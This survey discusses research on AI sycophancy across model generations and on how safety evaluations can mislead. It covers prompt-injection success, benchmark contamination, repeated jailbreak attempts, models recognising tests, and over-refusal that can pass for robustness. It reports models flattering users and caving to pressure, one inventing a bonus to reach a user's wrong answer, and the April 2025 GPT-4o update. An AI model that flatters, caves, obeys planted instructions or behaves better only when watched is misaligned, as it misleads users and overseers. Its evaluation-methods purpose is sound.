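| Echoing | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
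| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattering | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Between pretraining and release, all three models became less likely to give in to users and more likely to echo and flatter them. A single sycophancy score would have hidden these opposite changes. The directions of the changes are more reliable than the exact amounts, because the base models often produced malformed answers that the team had to filter out.

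### Larger models

Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models repeated the user's view more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that large base models already had this tendency, and that reinforcement learning on human preferences neither increased nor removed it.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a similar rise with size in Google's PaLM models. It also shows that models would agree with statements they could recognise as false. All but the smallest model rejected these statements nearly 100% of the time when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree with the statements when the user endorsed them. One explanation it offers for the rise is that larger models are better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion.

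Not every model showed this rise. According to Yao's team, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran part of Perez's test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no echoing of the user's views. Only OpenAI's later models, trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user.

Tests of whether models give in to pressure from users show the opposite pattern. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SYCON Bench, their new set of 500 five-turn conversations. In some conversations, the model had to defend an assigned side of a debate while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In the others, the user asked a question that assumed a stereotype or a false claim, then kept pressing the point. The scores show roughly how many turns a model lasted before giving in.

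| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

Larger models lasted longer in every column, as did DeepSeek's reasoning model. But size made a large difference only in the debates, where the prompt told the model to hold its side. Larger models generally follow instructions better, so part of that gain may come from obeying the prompt rather than from resisting the user. When the user persisted with a stereotype, even the largest Qwen model lasted little more than one turn.

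These results don't contradict Perez's, since a larger model may echo opinions more readily and still defend its own answers better. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) also found that smaller models did worse, but it measured a different behavior, whether six small vision models gave pictures high scores without citing evidence.

### Where in training it arises

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like to hear they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in the comparisons that developers use for preference training. They had a language model label the answers for qualities such as truthfulness, good writing and agreement with the user, then estimated which qualities predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors,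 so a model that learns to produce preferred answers could learn to agree with users.

Hong and colleagues concluded that training a model to be an assistant makes it more sycophantic. They compared six base models with their assistant versions. When the user kept pushing a stereotype, five of the six assistants gave in sooner than their base models. In debates, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position after the first objection 94% of the time, and the assistant version only 45%. But when the user kept pushing a false claim, four of the six assistants held out longer than their base models, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of pressure.

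Yao and colleagues argue that counting changed answers mixes up two things: how hard a claim pushes the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They tested 13 copies of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with and without a sentence suggesting a particular answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, its lead over the suggested answer is

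$$\text{lead}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that lead:

$$\text{push}=\text{lead}_{\text{before}}-\text{lead}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The lead is $\ln(60/20)$, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. If later training moves those probabilities to 95% and 1%, the lead grows to about 4.6, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model now looks less sycophantic, although the user's claim influences it just as much.

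The results were close to this. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed far less. The trained models therefore switched answers less often when the question included a suggestion, even though the suggestion influenced them at least as strongly. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training preserved such rankings in 196 of 200 comparisons, and in three of the model families it greatly increased the professor's influence. An attacker could exploit that influence by inventing an expert endorsement.

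The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a different answer instead, the released models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception. It switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, and less often than its base model. The main effects of a suggestion made with the question also held in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

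Yang's results conflict with this, since all three base models in that study often gave in. Both studies included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Tülu 3 was built. It gave in 59% of the time in Yang's test, but no more than about 20% of the time in Yao's, regardless of how confident it had been in its answer. The difference is probably due to the tests. In Yao's, the objection contained no argument, and the model replied with a single letter. In Yang's, the user made up to four rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and the model replied freely. A base model might keep its answer after a bare objection but still give in to an argument.

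The two studies agree more closely about the later stages. Yang and colleagues found that every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, three of them in OLMo 3, and by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Yao's tests, Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while an earlier OLMo model gave way more after each stage. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the developer's training recipe.

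Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a larger effect in a bigger model, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. The model was more likely to approve a choice if the user said they had already made it, by 19 points before preference training and 42 points after. People's preferences may also influence a model before that stage because, as Yang's team points out, developers took much of the fine-tuning data from stronger models that had themselves been through preference training.

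In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large collections of human comparisons between answers. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. This margin was 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was justified, for example when the user's claim was true. There were exceptions, such as in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, where the margin was 23.4 points for moral claims that the graders considered invalid. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in a collection built to represent diverse values.

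Sharma's finding is compatible with this, because a quality can predict people's choices better than most others and still predict them weakly. Training can also amplify a weak signal. Bhattacharjee's team trained a small Llama model on the scores of an automated judge, whose instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or played it down. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by 0.34 points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 points after 1,000. The team had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

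A product can also become more sycophantic without further training. When the same researchers placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 commercial and open models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The profiles were synthetic, so the averages may not match real use. Still, a company that adds a memory feature could cancel some of the benefit of a better model.

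### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a training change that made a release worse is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

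OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a week later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of past answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

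Before launch, standard evaluations had found no serious problems, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' judgement when it conflicts with the metrics. It also planned an optional early trial to collect users' feedback.

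The update did not change the model's name. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a comparison of GPT-4o with its successor depends on which version the researchers tested.

### Successive releases

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found a similar rise and fall across three generations of Google's Gemini. Keough tested eight models on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, such as false premises, claims of authority and demands for praise. Each model answered with no added instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking claims. An automated judge scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

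| Measure | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 2,340 | 3,225 | 3,265 |
| Average score, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| Average score, no special instructions | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Flash model only, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Demands for praise that the models challenged, no special instructions | 72.0% | 43.1% | 63.1% |

The overall difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 is statistically clear but small. Keough measures it with Cliff's delta, which compares a random response $X$ from the newer generation with a random response $Y$ from the older one:

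$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y).$$

The result was 0.19, meaning that the Gemini 2.5 response was the more sycophantic one 19 percentage points more often than it was the less sycophantic one. Pooling the conditions understates the difference users would have seen, because two thirds of the responses were generated under instructions that suppress sycophancy.

The regression was greatest for demands for praise and in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest model of its generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15 on those demands when given no special instructions. Overall, Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in Gemini 2.5, at 1.94 against 1.71, but slightly less so in Gemini 3.0. The audit included no Gemini 2.0 Pro model, so comparing whole generations is a little unfair, but the Flash models alone still show the rise and partial recovery.

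Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview judged the responses, although it was also one of the tested models and had the lowest average score. In a check on a subset of responses, a DeepSeek model scored all three generations about half a point lower than Gemini did, so Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured its own. But Gemini's scores agreed only weakly with human ratings of 73 responses, and the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person. The broad pattern is more believable than any small difference between models. The prompt also affected scores more than the generation did. The short instruction cut the average score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28.

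A wider comparison found little change over time. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user faced a decision, such as how to invest money, and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though the earliest models did so somewhat less than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has risen slightly, but the rise is not statistically significant ($p=0.136$). This is evidence against a large rise or fall in this kind of sycophancy, but it doesn't prove that the level has stayed flat. The test also covered only first replies, so it can't show how models behave under pressure.

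Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people rated a chatbot slightly less useful when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. OpenAI's trial users, by contrast, liked the faulty GPT-4o update. That update changed several things at once, so they may have liked something other than the flattery.

Parikh found a much clearer trend, but only for one way of asking. The study asked 106 models, released over about four years, about choices with no right answer, such as what to call a cat. It compared a neutral question ("Is Willow the better choice?") with one that invites agreement ("Willow is the better choice, right?"). The table shows the change in the rate of agreement, in percentage points, when "right?" was added.

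| Family | Early release | Recent release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: +4 | GPT-6.1 Sol: −28 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku: +7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: −39 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro: +4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: −9 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20: +5 | Grok 4.7: −3 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B: +16 | Qwen3.8 2.4T: −5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: +4 |

In five of the six families, early models agreed more when the user added "right?" and recent ones agreed less. Most of the early results could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement could not rise much because it already said yes to 91% of the neutral questions. But within families, the order of release had a correlation of −0.50 with the change in agreement.

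The trend disappeared when Parikh compared "Should I go with Willow?" with "I should go with Willow, right?". Both old and new models agreed less with the leading version. When the user said they had already settled on a name before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna was 28 points less likely to agree when the user added "right?", but 48 points more likely when the user said the choice was made. Both versions reveal the same preference, so the newer models seem to resist the wording rather than the user's wish for agreement. Developers may have trained them on requests worded that way, though the study can't confirm it. The contractor who wants a model to approve bad work would do better to state an opinion than to ask for agreement.

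## How measurement can create or hide a trend

In Parikh's tests, newer models looked less sycophantic with one wording of a question but not with others. A measurement artifact is a trend that comes from how researchers test models, not from a change in the models. Saturated tests and tests that change between releases are two common causes. Other causes are harder to spot because the test stays the same.

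### Attacks that fail because the model is weak

An injection works only if the agent reads the planted text, starts to follow it and manages to finish the attacker's task. The measured success rate is therefore a product:

$$\text{success rate}=P(\text{reads})\times P(\text{follows}\mid\text{reads})\times P(\text{completes}\mid\text{follows}).$$

A prompt injection succeeds if the agent reads it, follows it, and completes the task it contains. Only the rate at which the agent follows injections it has read measures resistance. Suppose an old agent reads 90% of injections, follows 60% of those it reads, and completes 10% of those it follows, so 5.4% of attacks succeed. Its successor also reads 90%, but follows only 30% of those and completes 60% of the ones it follows, so 16.2% succeed. The success rate triples because the new agent is better at completing tasks, even though it is half as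 likely to follow an injection it reads.

WASP, a test of web-browsing agents that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, helps separate the last two factors. As *Meta-SecAlign* explains, WASP records both whether an injection diverted the agent at any point and whether the agent completed the attacker's task. Diverted agents often failed to complete the task, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". According to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), attack success rates in WASP ranged from 16% to 86% for mainstream web agents.

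*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cautiously counts an attack as successful whenever it diverts the agent, even if the agent doesn't finish the attacker's task. This measure is better for comparing generations, because the next model may be able to finish the task. The completion rate also matters to someone deciding whether to use today's agent.

An agent can also look secure because it never read the attack. In one of WASP's original tasks, the user asks the agent to post a comment on a software issue saying that someone is working on it. The injection is in the issue's description, which the agent doesn't need to read. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) fixed this by making the correct comment depend on what the description says.

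A model's lack of ability may also affect tests of sycophancy. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) gave models mathematical word problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. A reply counted as sycophantic if its final answer matched the user's number. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 never gave the user's number, while GPT-5.1 gave it 8% of the time. GPT-3.5's lower rate may reflect weaker ability rather than greater safety, since it solved only 43% of these problems, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1. On 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave the user's number 24% to 32% of the time.

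The figures for the easier problems come from runs in which a second model checked the answers, while the 0% and 8% come from runs without a checker. Chang also ran the hard problems with a checker, which allows a fairer comparison. The ranges cover different checkers.

| Model, with a checker | Hard problems | Easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 24–32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3–4% | 0.2–0.4% |

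The newer model is slightly worse on hard problems and far better on easier ones, so a researcher could report either trend by choosing the difficulty. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere reports a rate of 0% for GPT-3.5 on the easier problems, apparently with the same method.

Chang's explanation is that a model needs some skill to justify a wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly calculated a total of 360 stories, then invented a 10% bonus to reach the user's 396. GPT-3.5 tended to get lost on hard problems and arrive at a number that was neither correct nor the user's. This explanation is plausible, but a model can copy the user's number without any mathematical skill. When GPT-3.5 had no checker and wasn't told to put its own result first, it gave the user's number on 68% to 87% of the easier problems. The instructions may therefore matter as much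 as capability.

The usual check is to ask each question without the user's claim first, then score only the questions that the model got right, as Howe's and Wang's teams did. Chang's figures allow a rough version of this check. Among replies that gave either the correct answer or the user's answer, GPT-5.1 gave the user's answer in 8 of 84 cases (9.5%) and GPT-3.5 in none of 43. With only 43 cases, GPT-3.5's true rate could be as high as about 7%, so this is weak evidence that the newer model is worse. A better version of the check uses only questions that every model can answer, because the usual one scores each model on a different set.

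### Too little room to move

When a study counts abandoned correct answers as a share of all trials, a model can look steady because it gave few correct answers in the first place. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models to judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, was genuine. After each answer, the user disagreed and asked the model to reconsider. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned a correct answer in 18.0% of all trials, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. Jittham treats this as a sign that more capable models do not resist pressure better.

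But a model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one, so the last column below shows the number of abandoned answers divided by the number that were correct at first.

| Model | First answer correct | Correct answer abandoned, share of all trials | Correct answer abandoned, share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
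| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |

The gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 almost disappears, and in the other two pairs the reasoning model holds on to its correct answers better.

Jittham offers a different explanation, a ceiling effect. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so that share could not rise much. However, the user always argued for the opposite of the model's answer, which usually meant arguing for "fake", and GPT-4.1 had plenty of room to move in that direction. Across the six models, the share of reviews initially called genuine was also only weakly correlated with how often a model gave way ($r=-0.16$, $p=0.77$).

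Even the corrected figures are only a rough guide. Random guessing would score 50% on this task, so many of DeepSeek-V3's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and abandoning a guess is hardly a serious failing. The reported results are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 lost a correct answer in 13.0% of trials and gained one in 2.5%, which should have lowered its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but the reported fall is 3.5.

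The same problem arises with any score near 0% or 100%. Comparing the probabilities that models assign to answers, as Yao and colleagues did, can reveal changes that don't appear in the final answers.

### Training on the test

Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or because its questions end up in pretraining text. A later model may then score better partly because it came out later. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests published in early 2024. They tried 13 kinds of attack on ten models.

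As checks, they then wrote new requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench, and fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench itself. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Models | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

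The newer models led the original older models by 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and by 36.0 on the new requests, so about 90% of the lead remained. Familiarity with the particular requests in HarmBench can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Fine-tuning on HarmBench cut the older models' average attack success rate by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on requests they hadn't seen. If the models had only memorised the test, the second figure would have been close to zero. Training on a test can therefore produce real improvement, although a lower attack success rate could also mean that a model has learned to refuse too much. Two columns of results for the fine-tuned models are identical, probably because of a copying error. In the other two columns, the rate fell by 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and by 18 for Mistral on the new requests, which still suggests a general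 improvement.

The 90% figure has two limits. First, the new requests were tested with the same 13 published attack methods, so a developer that had trained against those methods would do well on both sets, and its models might still fail against a new method. Second, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the two most resistant models in the study. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 55% of the time on average against the four older models and 37% against all six newer ones, a difference of only 18 points. Two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were about as vulnerable as the worst of the older ones.

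An average can also hide a single model that has trained on the test. Two of the attacks never worked against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench, but they succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new requests. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove memorisation, because some results moved just as far in the other direction. For example, the success rate of one attack on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% to 12%.

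A stronger check would use requests and attack methods kept secret until after a model's release, and would include every release instead of a chosen few.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

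The formula overstates the danger in practice. The table applies it to Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder reported them.

| Attempts | Formula, with $p=4.7\%$ | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap probably arises because scenarios differ in difficulty. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, the correct expression for $N$ scenarios is the average

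$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

This can never be higher than the first formula's result with the average $p$, because extra attempts add little in a scenario where the attacker has probably succeeded already. A simple mixture comes close to Opus 4.5's results. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures could fit too and would give different forecasts for 1,000 attempts.

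The error was also large for Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards. A single-attempt rate of 17.8% implies near-certain success within 200 attempts, but VentureBeat reported 78.6%. The error can be small when attempts are few and success is rare. Single-attempt rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5 imply rates of 7.2% and 3.0% within 15 attempts. The measured rates were 5.5% and 2.0%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Rounding may account for part of that gap, and Opus 5 has the lower rate in both the predictions and the measurements.

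However, the order of two models can reverse. For example, attacks on model A might succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on model B succeed 20% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

If model A replaced model B, the developer could report that the attack success rate had halved, based on a test with one attempt per scenario. But A is far easier to break with repeated attempts, so customers facing persistent attackers would be much worse off.

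The choice of denominator can cause similar confusion. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of all attempts. The figure for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. The share of environments the attacker broke into at least once could be as low as 1.4%, if every attempt succeeded in those environments and none succeeded elsewhere. It would be about 76% if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success.

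Developers could settle such questions by reporting the success rate for each scenario separately and at several numbers of attempts, but few do. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo without showing how the success rate grew with repeated attempts.

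### Caution that looks like resistance or failure

A model that rejects nearly everything will rarely accept a false claim. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, therefore scored models separately on valid and invalid claims about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was good at rejecting invalid claims about associations, but it also rejected 60% of the valid ones, which a test of only false claims would not have shown.

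Scoring can also make caution look like a decline. On questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. GPT-5.2 scored lower because it answered 92% of the questions by saying that the answer depended on missing information, not because it agreed with more false claims. Whether such an answer is a fault depends on how much information the question gives.

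A model can appear more secure because it refuses or hedges more often. Testers can detect this by including valid claims and harmless tasks, and by counting refusals and hedged answers separately from errors. The same check applies to prompt injection tests, where Chen's team suspected that unnecessary refusals accounted for some of the frontier models' apparent resistance.

### Models that recognise a test

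Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its measured security will be better than its security in real use. Let $a$ be the share of test cases that the model recognises, $r_1$ the attack success rate in those cases, and $r_0$ the rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_0.$$

Suppose that, for both an old and a new model, the rate is 2% when the model recognises a test ($r_1$) and 10% when it doesn't ($r_0$). If the old model recognises 10% of the test cases and the new one 60%, the measured rate falls from 9.2% to 5.2%. But if neither model mistakes real work for a test, the rate in real use is 10% for both, and users would see no improvement.

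Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity on prompts resembling each and used the average difference to build detectors called linear probes. On 400 new prompts, the probes separated the two kinds better in larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power law.

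The method may exaggerate the trend. The researchers built a probe for every layer of each model and reported the best one. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to get a high score by luck. The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, because they suspected those models had already seen some evaluation data.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2, and found no general law. The scores below run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or real use.

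| Model | Best probe score | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fell as the models grew. In Qwen2.5, the probe score went up and down, and the model with the highest score did no better than chance when asked directly, so a signal inside a model is not enough to show that the model will use it. Manek also checked in two ways whether models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it in the Qwen models, which weakens the case for leaving those models out. The two studies used different versions of Gemma and Llama, so they don't contradict each other about any particular model. However, a law that holds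 for only some model families is a poor basis for forecasts.

These open models are also much smaller than the frontier systems, so neither study's results may carry over to those.

Nobody seems to have shown yet that this awareness changes how often attacks succeed. Neither Chaudhary's team nor Manek attacked the models. Awareness could even make attacks succeed more often, since a model that recognises a simulated inbox might follow a planted instruction because nothing real is at stake. It is also hard to separate awareness from resistance, because an obvious injection is a clue that the situation is a test. A model that flags an input as a likely planted attack may resist it in real use as well as in a test.

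With open models, researchers could experiment directly by strengthening and weakening the internal signal during an injection test and checking whether the success rate changes. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, earlier work adjusted the signal both ways by altering a model's activity while it ran. With closed models, outsiders could run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, though the two settings might also differ in how hard the task is.

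### Direction of each bias

| Artifact | Effect on a trend between generations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models can't finish the attack | Makes old models look too safe, which can hide an improvement | Count diversions; use tasks that every model can do |
| The agent never reads the attack | Either direction, depending on which model reads less | Make the task depend on the text that contains the attack |
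| Too little room to move | Makes models with few correct answers look steadier than they are | Divide by the cases that could have changed |
| Training on the test | Makes new models look too safe | Use unpublished requests and unpublished attack methods |
| A selective choice of models | Either direction | Include every release |
| Too few attempts | Either direction; can reverse the order of two models | Report several numbers of attempts, for each scenario |
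| Excessive caution | Makes cautious models look too safe, or too weak if hedging counts as failure | Add valid claims and harmless tasks; count hedging separately |
| Evaluation awareness | Would make new models look too safe if awareness grows and makes them more careful; unproven | Vary the realism of the test or the strength of the internal signal |

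## What can be forecast about future models

A trend that passes all of these checks still describes only past models. Extending a security trend to the next model is riskier than extending a capability trend, because attackers who fail will try something else, whereas a physics problem stays the same however good models become at physics.

A forecast of security needs assumptions about how skilled attackers are, how often they try and which models help them. For example, the success rate of attacks on the capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues falls if attackers stay as they are, and stays flat if they improve as fast as their targets. The forecast also needs assumptions about how much effort the developer will put into defence, and about what companies will let the model do, because an agent that can send money is a better target than one that can only summarise.

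### From a small test to heavy use

The best-tested forecasting method avoids most of these assumptions by asking a narrower question: if a model behaves well on a thousand test queries, what will happen over a hundred thousand similar ones? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A query that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$, and convert it to a score:

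$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, set $S=1/n$ and solve for $\psi$. Converting back to a probability gives a power law:

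$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 have a $-\ln p$ of at most 12, and the top one in 1,000 has a value of 9. A tenfold increase in queries multiplied that value by 0.75, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

| One query in | $-\ln p_n$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
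|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.6% | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly have shown no harmful answers, yet the worst of 100,000 queries should draw one about once in 160 tries. Small probabilities also add up over repeated attacks, so the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

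Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

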